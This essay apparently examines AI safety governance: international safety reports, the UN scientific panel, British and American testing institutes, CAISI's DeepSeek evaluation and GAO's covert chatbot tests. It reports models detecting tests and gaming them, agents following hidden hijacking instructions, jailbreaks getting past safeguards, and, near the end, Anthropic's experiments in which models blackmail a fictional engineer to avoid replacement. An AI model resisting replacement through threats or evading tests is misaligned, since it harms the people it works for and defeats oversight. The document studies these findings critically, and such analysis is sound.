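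Keeping recommendations out of the report has proved difficult. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), states in its conclusion that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks, which is advice to governments, though vague. Readers also turn descriptions into advice. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from the sustainable development institute IISD, says the 2026 edition recommends layering several methods of managing risk. The 2026 edition only describes layering as more robust, though a minister would probably take that as a recommendation too.

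### The climate panel's alternative

The usual comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988. Scientists write its assessments, and governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this procedure with winning political support from all 195 participating governments. They also list its costs. Approval takes a long time, it brings political negotiation into a scientific summary, and governments may soften passages they dislike. (Lucia Velasco is also one of the writers of the AI report.)

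Speed matters more for AI than for climate. The climate panel has completed six assessments since 1988. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was finished on 5 December 2024 and was already out of date when it appeared. In between, OpenAI had announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to keep these gains in mind when reading the risk assessments. A body that needed 195 governments to agree on each line could hardly have added such a note in time. Bengio's team published two more updates before the 2026 edition.

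The drawback is that no government has to defend the AI report. A government that has approved a sentence about climate change cannot easily dismiss it later as one scientist's opinion. But approval does not bind the next government, as the United States showed when it left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

Some proposals fall between the two designs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council change the wording of the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds vote, with notes of dissent. This would be quicker than requiring unanimity, but voting is a poor way to establish facts. Instead of voting, the climate panel's scientists meet repeatedly to argue out their differences, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Where they still disagree, they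 describe the uncertainty with standard terms tied to a scale of likelihoods.

Bommasani, who helped write all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, considers it the best available synthesis of the evidence. But he points out that its writers record existing agreement and have no procedure for building more. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the job of building agreement.

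### Three editions and three summits

Bengio's team published the interim edition for the Seoul summit in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. Bengio excluded companies from the process to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. The writers had good reason to consult the companies, which know things that outsiders do not. But this also gave the companies a chance to argue over how the report described their products.

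The summits changed more than the report did. Bletchley hosted a "Safety Summit", Paris an "Action Summit" in February 2025 and Delhi an "Impact Summit" in February 2026. The ministers' forewords to the report shifted in a similar way. In 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote of the "opportunities and risks" of AI. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the Labour government that had since taken office, did not use the word "risk" in his 2026 foreword, and wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption.

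The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

India's foreword doesn't quite match the report's new scope. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the government that hosted the Delhi summit, tied AI safety to inclusion and called for fair access to data and computing power. He also wrote that the new edition reviewed the concentration of power. The 2025 edition had separate sections on market concentration and on the global divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition has neither among its risk sections. India had its own reasons to want those subjects discussed, since a few foreign companies develop most of the leading models.

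### How the wording on loss of control changed

"Loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It is the most disputed risk in the report, so it is a good test of whether the report's wording follows the evidence.

In 2024 the writers named loss of control among the worst possible outcomes and said that experts had not agreed on how likely such outcomes were or when they might occur. In 2025, in a passage that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes, they reported "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They said opinion about the next several years varied greatly, with some experts considering loss of control implausible and others considering it likely.

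Bengio and colleagues repeated in 2026 that current systems could not pose this risk, but added that the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in tests, so developers might miss dangerous capabilities before release. The executive summary's paragraph on this risk no longer describes the range of expert opinion.

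The additions reflect new evidence, but they also weaken the sentence before them. If models can detect tests, the results are less reliable evidence of what the models cannot do. The writers could answer that their judgement also depends on experience outside tests, where AI agents still made basic errors. Even so, they might have explained how much the new evidence had reduced their confidence.

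The warning did not soften as the American government lost interest in AI safety. This suggests that giving Bengio the final word protected the text from political pressure. But Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so the same arrangement might make it harder to tone down the warning if the evidence became more reassuring.

Legislators have made rules about loss of control, mostly about process, without waiting for experts to agree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53, a law that followed the failure of SB 1047, included loss of control among the incidents that developers must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk that companies should assess and reduce.

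### Paris and the American withdrawal

The Paris summit opened less than two weeks after the 2025 edition came out. Vice President J. D. Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. At Bletchley in 2023, his predecessor Kamala Harris had said the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Bommasani quotes the two speeches together to show why such summits are a bad place to form a scientific consensus.

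The change of government explains this better than any change in the evidence. Between the speeches, researchers had found that AI was advancing quickly, and nothing in the 2025 edition suggested that the risks had gone away. Vance objected to the focus on risk. He did not need to reject any of the report's findings, because faster progress also means larger benefits.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. Tech.co's headline, *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, is misleading because the statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Vance had warned against partnerships with "authoritarian" regimes, which Tech.co took as aimed at China. British officials said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain continued to run the secretariat of the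 AI report, so its refusal to sign was not a rejection of the science. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" because he thought it had done too little about safety.

The Trump administration initially stayed involved in the report. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department had been the American nominee for the first two editions, and in July 2025 the UK government still listed an American panel member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. But the 2026 edition names 29 countries, not including the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked for an explanation.

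It seems more likely that the administration did not want its name on any international report than that it disliked the contents of this one. The 2026 edition had dropped bias and environmental damage, which are close to the topics the administration wanted out of federal guidance on AI risk, so if the contents were the problem, the 2025 edition should have bothered it more. The United States had also just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Still, somebody in Washington may have objected to a passage for reasons that are not public.

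The American government's departure had little practical effect. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so staying would have committed the American government to very little.

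### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly agreed on the terms of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and later voted to appoint its 40 members, over US objections. Bommasani had already suggested that the panel's role might be at risk after President Trump's speech to the United Nations in September 2025. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

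The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also covered subjects that Bengio's other team had dropped, including human rights and the environment. It reported that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent.

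Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, can describe a dispute and leave it open. The consensus requirement makes each finding harder to dismiss, but it excludes minority opinions, whether alarming or reassuring. It also delays the use of early evidence, which is an odd choice for a panel that warns governments that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

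Experts can also agree more easily on some kinds of statement than on others. Ressa summarised one of the panel's conclusions as "control is not guaranteed". An expert who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can agree with that, because a guarantee is a high standard. A newspaper reader could easily take it to mean that scientists expect to lose control, which the panel did not claim.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. Others were less careful to separate the evidence from policy advice. At the launch António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments, "Do not wait." The National wrote that the report urged governments to cooperate more closely and invest in technical expertise.

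### What governments and state media took from it

Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN dialogue on AI governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American speaker, White House adviser Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU already had an AI law to defend, so this looks like substantiating use. But the EU was postponing the law's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, which is hard to reconcile with a warning about lower standards.

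In written consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel's report supported both priorities. It warned about unsafe systems and argued that countries needed infrastructure, skilled people and competent public services to influence how AI develops. India had asked for much the same in its foreword to the International AI Safety Report that February.

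Chinese state media did not play down the danger. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio on deceptive AI behaviour and on the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. It left out the American and Chinese shares of computing power and Ressa's warning that power was becoming concentrated. A Chinese official might have found these awkward, since China has the second-largest share of computing power and presents itself as a partner to poorer countries. But Xinhua took nearly everything from the panel's press release, which may be why it left them out.

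China Daily, a state newspaper, was more selective about the International AI Safety Report. It drew attention to the report's mention of China's own safety framework and to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Readers could have concluded that international experts had endorsed Chinese policy, although the report endorses no country's approach. The newspaper did mention that the report makes no policy recommendations.

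Chinese lawmakers may have used the report more seriously than the press did. Tanner and colleagues also summarise an anonymous discussion among specialists, some of whom said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, the lawmakers' use of the report is closer to instrumental use, because the categories affect which risks officials track. China and the United States also pursued AI diplomacy outside the United Nations. China was setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to in July, and the United States agreed in September to discuss AI directly with China.

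### Disputes over authors, subjects and dissent

Bengio's position is an obvious target for critics because he chairs one report, co-chairs the other, and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noticed that the two reports had helped different international forums converge on the same risks. Since the reports share a chair, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews. A week after the UN report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

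The best reply is that Bengio's team included people who disagree with him. Casper and Bommasani, who oppose each other over "evidence-based" policy, both helped write all three editions. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe, was a senior adviser. However, the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so the list of names doesn't show who was persuaded.

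Others think the International AI Safety Report gives too much weight to speculative risks. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, objected in 2024 that the tone was "excessively negative" and might suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever governments did. He also wanted more about education, democracy and human rights. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope instead, though it still discusses plenty of documented harm, including fraud, fake intimate images and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues defend the narrower scope on the grounds that governments most need help where the science is least certain, and that the UN panel would cover broader concerns. That division of labour is reasonable now that both reports exist, but the UN panel had not yet published anything in February 2026.

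The objection about hidden dissent is harder to answer. Seoighe was the only panel member whose differing views appeared in an appendix to the 2024 edition, and the contents pages for 2025 and 2026 list no such appendix. Perhaps nobody asked for one, or the writers dealt with the objections in the text. The UK government says that the report highlights uncertainty, consensus and dissent, and the 2025 passage on loss of control does this well. But a minister who reads "some consider it implausible" cannot tell whether "some" means three experts or half the field. Bengio could help by adopting the climate panel's scale of likelihoods and its practice of publishing comments from dissenting authors and reviewers, without giving governments a veto over the text.

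## Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Both international reports rely on tests run by others, many of them by the companies that sell the models. In November 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes to do some of the testing themselves. Britain has since renamed its institute once, and the United States has renamed its own twice. An institute's work depends more on what it tests, how much money it has and what it may publish than on its name, though critics and supporters often treated a new name as a new policy.

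### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million. Its founding document listed four areas for testing: dangerous capabilities (such as help with weapons), effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

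On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office.

Much of this was relabelling, since the institute's staff had since 2023 been testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The timing suggests that the new name was partly for an American audience, though ministers did not give this as their reason. Labour had been in office for seven months but Trump for less than four weeks, and Kyle announced the change at a security conference in Munich three days after the Paris summit ended.

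The institute kept working on the more speculative risks after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covered two years of test results from before and after the name change. It reported that capabilities were improving rapidly in every area tested and doubling every eight months in some. Ministers could cite that finding to argue for either growth or caution.

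### The American institute becomes a centre

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to investigate foreign influence through rival countries' AI and to help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Limiting the work to "demonstrable" risks largely excludes loss of control, which researchers can forecast but have not yet shown. But the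 controlled studies of chatbots published by then had not demonstrated a biological weapons risk either, so Lutnick seems to have applied the standard only to risks he didn't already take seriously.

The institute's role and funding changed less. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as "more or less the same", since the centre would still test models, write voluntary guidance and deal with the companies. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the centre was still getting $10 million a year in 2026.

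The centre was, however, more openly meant to serve industry. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Serena Oduro (2025) contrasted its role as industry's main point of contact with the old institute's promise to work with universities and civil society as well. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research institute that wanted more attention to bias and discrimination, but she does not blame Trump alone for their neglect. In November 2023 she attended the workshop that launched the old institute, where officials proposed a working group on society and technology. They later turned it into a group on safety and security.

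"Ideological bias" in AI systems received more attention under Trump. Managers told staff to give priority to reducing it in the systems they tested, according to a *Wired* report recounted in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The administration's usual complaint was about "woke AI".

### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model alarmed American technology investors in January 2025. The AI Action Plan required the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The centre released its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September.

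NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The centre used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that outsiders could not inspect.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The centre also found that one American model could match V3.1's performance across 13 benchmarks at a 35 per cent lower cost on average.

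The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails or web pages it reads. In a simulated workplace, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. When the researchers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

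The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. For an American company using DeepSeek in English, the difference was therefore only two or three percentage points.

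### How officials and critics described it

Lutnick called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a warning about security, at least for companies that want to build agents on DeepSeek's models. They give weaker support to "far behind", because the largest gap was 20 per cent. Tests of one company's models also cannot show much about foreign AI in general.

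The press broadened the claims in similar ways. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, wrote that three DeepSeek models fell behind four American ones "across almost every benchmark", but NIST had said this only about the best model from each side. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) applied the verdict on DeepSeek to Chinese models in its headline.

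Eric Hartford, who makes open models himself, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. The point is relevant because looking for backdoors was among the centre's new tasks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. But it is only mildly reassuring, because the published results cover how the models answered requests and responded to attacks, and such tests might not reveal a hidden backdoor.

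The cost comparison was also weak. NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35 per cent figure was for only one model. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that this was a smaller American model and that the centre had acknowledged limits to the comparison. Comparing against a smaller model is fair if it does the job equally well, but a buyer who needed the best American model would not have saved 35 per cent.

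The security results have a further problem. The centre ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service, whereas outsiders can only use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through services run by their developers or cloud companies. Testing DeepSeek's models this way was right for a business that downloads them, but the results are less informative for someone who uses the DeepSeek app. A separate result for gpt-oss would help, since people can download that too, but the announcement gives only one jailbreak figure for all the American models.

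The government's later behaviour did not match Lutnick's alarm. In March 2026, during the administration's bitter dispute with Anthropic, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that officials had not designated DeepSeek a supply chain risk. If officials had used the evaluation to decide whom to trust, DeepSeek would have been an obvious candidate for that designation.

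### Were faults in American models publicised?

In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that public jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the American institute described new hijacking attacks on agents running on the same model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest older one.

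After its name changed, the centre kept looking for faults in American products but publicised them less. In September 2025, the month of the DeepSeek release, OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company had already fixed. OpenAI described these flaws in an account of successful cooperation, whereas a cabinet secretary warned the public about DeepSeek's.

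Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. American companies give the centre early access to their models voluntarily and could stop if it embarrassed them, whereas DeepSeek had given it no such access. Testers also normally let a company fix a security flaw before they announce it. But the main reason is that the AI Action Plan specifically asked for published evaluations of Chinese models.

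CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In an early 2026 post on agent hijacking, CAISI repeated that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones. That spring, CAISI (2026) estimated that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

These later evaluations suggest that politics influenced the centre's choice of models more than its conclusions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more mixed than Lutnick's remarks about foreign AI would have led readers to expect. It said that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks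 worked on it. The centre criticised the model's safeguards, which blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on American models. It also warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security.

### The centre stops publishing

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in June, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the White House made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to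 stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The newspaper attributed its accounts of the removed announcement and the instruction to stop publishing to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The halt was evidently not complete. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but quotes a market value from 17 July, so it must have come out weeks after the reported order. This exception suited the government's existing position, whatever the reason for it. Officials may have thought that describing a model anyone could download would reveal no secrets. They may also have minded less about publishing the weaknesses of a Chinese product.

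By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which used Trump's preferred term for AI. The renaming reflected little change in its work. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, still described it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. The changes to who supervised the centre and what it could publish mattered more.

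On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the US centre's director had resigned a few months after taking over in the spring, and that the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's. The British institute kept publishing, including results from its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that year.

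The article's most serious claim was that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It rests on two former government officials who spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions for current staff. Former officials may have their own grievances, and an informal arrangement leaves few documents to check. But the news site The Information had reported a similar plan in October, quoting an unnamed White House official. Under that plan, three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

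### Lost independence or greater influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which would allow more secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The article reports no case of an altered finding, though outsiders have no way to discover one when an agency publishes nothing.

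Others argued that moving closer to the president could give a tiny agency more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a civilian office with no permanent head cannot easily make the rest of the government listen, and the White House official quoted by The Information gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for the move. The government could also be making serious use of assessments it keeps secret. Under Boswell's test, wide publicity is a sign of other motives, so the secret assessments of 2026 might be influencing policy more than the DeepSeek evaluation did, which came with a press release and remarks from the secretary.

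If the centre was gaining influence, one would expect a larger budget, a permanent director or some decision that visibly followed from its tests. By early November it had neither a larger budget nor a permanent director, and secrecy made it hard to tell whether any decision had followed from its tests. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, sits on that advisory council. In June he warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation.

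OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The company had worked with the centre's staff since the Biden administration and probably preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who might delay its products. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the centre was independent of industry, though it suggests the centre's technical work was good.

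### The Government Accountability Office tests four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on behalf of Congress, so the White House could not order it to stop publishing. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In March 2026, a Republican congressman from Texas, August Pfluger, requested a related review of how malicious groups use AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

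In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards activated at some point, but each chatbot supplied usable information within 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" and withheld the prompts, the methods and the name of the chatbot behind each result.

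GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, two weeks after elections in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. If Hassan had wanted to use the report in the campaign, an October release would have served her better.

The report has clear limits. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. GAO assessed whether the chatbots' information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. Some of the information was wrong, including maps and a proposed date on which no event was due (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026). The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

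GAO was less careful in its summary statements. It concluded that malicious people carrying out "the plans generated by AI" could have caused grave harm, which credits the chatbots with the investigators' contribution. The report's title, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), calls the plans "viable" and omits the qualifier "largely". In a GAO video about the report, Kevin Walsh, one of its authors, went beyond what four conversations with chatbots can support when he compared the technology with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and placed it "a step before that".

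### What the companies and Hassan made of it

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that Anthropic objected mainly to GAO's lack of a baseline. GAO did not test what the same investigators could have found on the ordinary internet, so it could not measure uplift. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its investigation. The MIT classroom exercise of 2023 also lacked a baseline.

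The objection is correct, but GAO also wanted to know whether the safeguards worked, and that question needs no baseline. Four tests are too few to estimate how often safeguards fail, but the safeguards failed in all four, which is still informative. If each chatbot had a 90 per cent chance of withstanding such an attempt, and the attempts were independent, all four would fail only once in 10,000 times. Even with a 50 per cent chance, all four would fail about 6 per cent of the time. So the tests are decent evidence that determined and skilled people could get past the safeguards of spring 2026, but very little evidence about how much they would gain by doing so.

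All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The company reviewed 325 of the responses, said three fell short of its policies, and reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced those three. Nobody outside the company had checked this. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reasons to keep its methods out of a public document, but outsiders cannot easily assess a finding that even the developers cannot reproduce.

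Hassan left out nearly all of these qualifications. She said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack, although the people who had done this were experienced government investigators. She added that without action by Congress, a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when – not if". GAO had not estimated the likelihood of an attack. Some newspapers overstated the findings in a different way. The Hindustan Times headline *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) implies that the chatbots had failed an official standard, but no such standard existed.

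Hassan, who was about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, promised that one of its first hearings would be on AI safety and said she would look into requiring more rigorous testing. She had called the risk serious enough to investigate before there were any results, so the report mostly helped her argue for something she already wanted. Her proposal fits the evidence better than her rhetoric does, because better tests could supply the comparison GAO lacked. The centre at the Commerce Department was well placed to run them, since it had years of practice designing tests and companies had given it versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. In November 2026, however, it was not publishing the results.

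## Anthropic's blackmail experiment and espionage report, 2025

Anthropic complained in 2026 that the GAO had tested chatbots without a baseline. In July 2025 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had made similar complaints about a group of experiments, including one of Anthropic's in which its Claude model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese spies had used Claude to attack real companies and government agencies. Because Anthropic sells AI and asks governments to regulate it, critics said the company published such findings to frighten legislators into burdening its rivals.

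### The blackmail scenario

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing how they tested it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test in which researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave the model emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

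Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values. In the same passage, Anthropic said it had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. The company did not think the troubling behaviour it had found in Claude Opus 4 amounted to a major new risk.

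In June Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace it that afternoon with a model with opposite aims. Other emails revealed that Kyle, the executive behind the change, was having an affair. In another version, the researchers assigned no goal and described the new model as an improvement with the same priorities, leaving only the threat of replacement. They ran each version 100 times per model.

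| Model | Developer | Blackmail with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% | about 0 |
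| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0 | about 0 |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. The popular account of the experiment, in which AI fights for its survival, fits Claude Opus 4 much better than GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to defend.

Anthropic acknowledged how artificial the scenario was. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, so the Claude figures come from a search for bad behaviour. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board. The prompts also put the important facts close together, which may have created what the researchers called a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where the model uses the affair because the story mentions it. They wrote that their work "in no way suggested that models have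 a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

Anthropic also tried asking Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 65 per cent of 500 runs it answered that it was, and it blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of those. In the 21 per cent of runs where it called the situation real, the rate was 55 per cent. Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail. That is possible, though the researchers acknowledged that a model's stated reasoning may not show why it acted. The same figures imply that asking the question lowered the overall rate from at least 86 per cent to between 16 and 30 per cent. The rate is hard to apply to any real office because a few extra lines of text can change it this much.

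### How the result spread

Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), was accurate but incomplete. Fox Business' headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, presented the model's behavior in one scenario as a general habit, and the article opened by claiming that the model had the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Both articles later explained that the emails were fictional, but people who saw only the headlines would not have known this.

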